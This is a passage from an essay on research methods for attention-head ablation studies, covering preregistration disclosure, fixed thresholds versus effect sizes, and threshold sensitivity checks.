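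Researchers disclose departures from their plans less often than they should. Willroth and Atherton cite a review of 27 preregistered psychology studies, 25 of which had departed from their plans. Of those 25, 36% disclosed none of the changes. In their own survey of 34 journal editors, disclosed changes either didn't affect the editors' view of a paper or slightly improved it, while undisclosed changes made it much worse. Huang published the specificity rerun even though it weakened the original claim, and this should therefore make the other results more credible.

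### Fixed thresholds or effect sizes without a verdict

The main argument for a fixed threshold is that it makes it possible for the hypothesis to fail. The researcher has to say before the test how much damage would count as disruption, and can't then describe whatever happens as support. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* adds that a more specific preset claim, such as a predicted range for the effect, is more valuable if it passes the test. A predicted loss of 50–70% is more likely to be wrong than a prediction of any loss.

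The case against a verdict is that a threshold puts 49% and 51% in opposite categories, though they are almost the same result. The 50% threshold is also partly arbitrary, and its meaning depends on the type of ablation. The same heads could easily pass under zero ablation and fail under a gentler method.

Some statisticians also hold that the same data support a claim equally well whether the researcher made it before or after the experiment. Mayo replies that this view leaves out how often the procedure would have produced a misleading result. Her reply seems especially strong for ablation studies, where researchers can choose from so many measures, replacement values and groups of heads.

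Tomek and colleagues consider yes-or-no rules useful where researchers need formal control of errors, as in preregistered work, but often unnecessary in exploratory work. In both cases, they want papers to report effect sizes, ideally with a measure of uncertainty. This seems right for head ablation too. A paper can report both a verdict and an effect size, and a reader who prefers a threshold of 30% can then apply it to a reported interval of 33–49%.

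When a threshold is somewhat arbitrary, a sensitivity check can show whether the exact value matters. Cho and colleagues chose which heads to ablate with a threshold of −5%, meaning that a head qualified if ablating it alone lowered a measure of task-related information in the model's internal state by more than 5%. They then varied the threshold and repeated the joint ablation. At every threshold from −20% to 0, ablating the selected heads together did more damage than ablating random heads. Thresholds stricter than −20% selected no heads, and thresholds looser than 0 selected many or all of them.

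This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly −5%, but the check covered only one model and one dataset, on prompts where the right label was missing from the examples. These heads generally had a much weaker effect when the label was present, so the range of workable thresholds could be narrower there. Cho and colleagues also cite the results of this check as a reason for choosing 3.5% or 5%, so it can't show that they chose the threshold independently of the outcome. This is less of a concern because almost any moderate threshold would have led to the same conclusion on this dataset.
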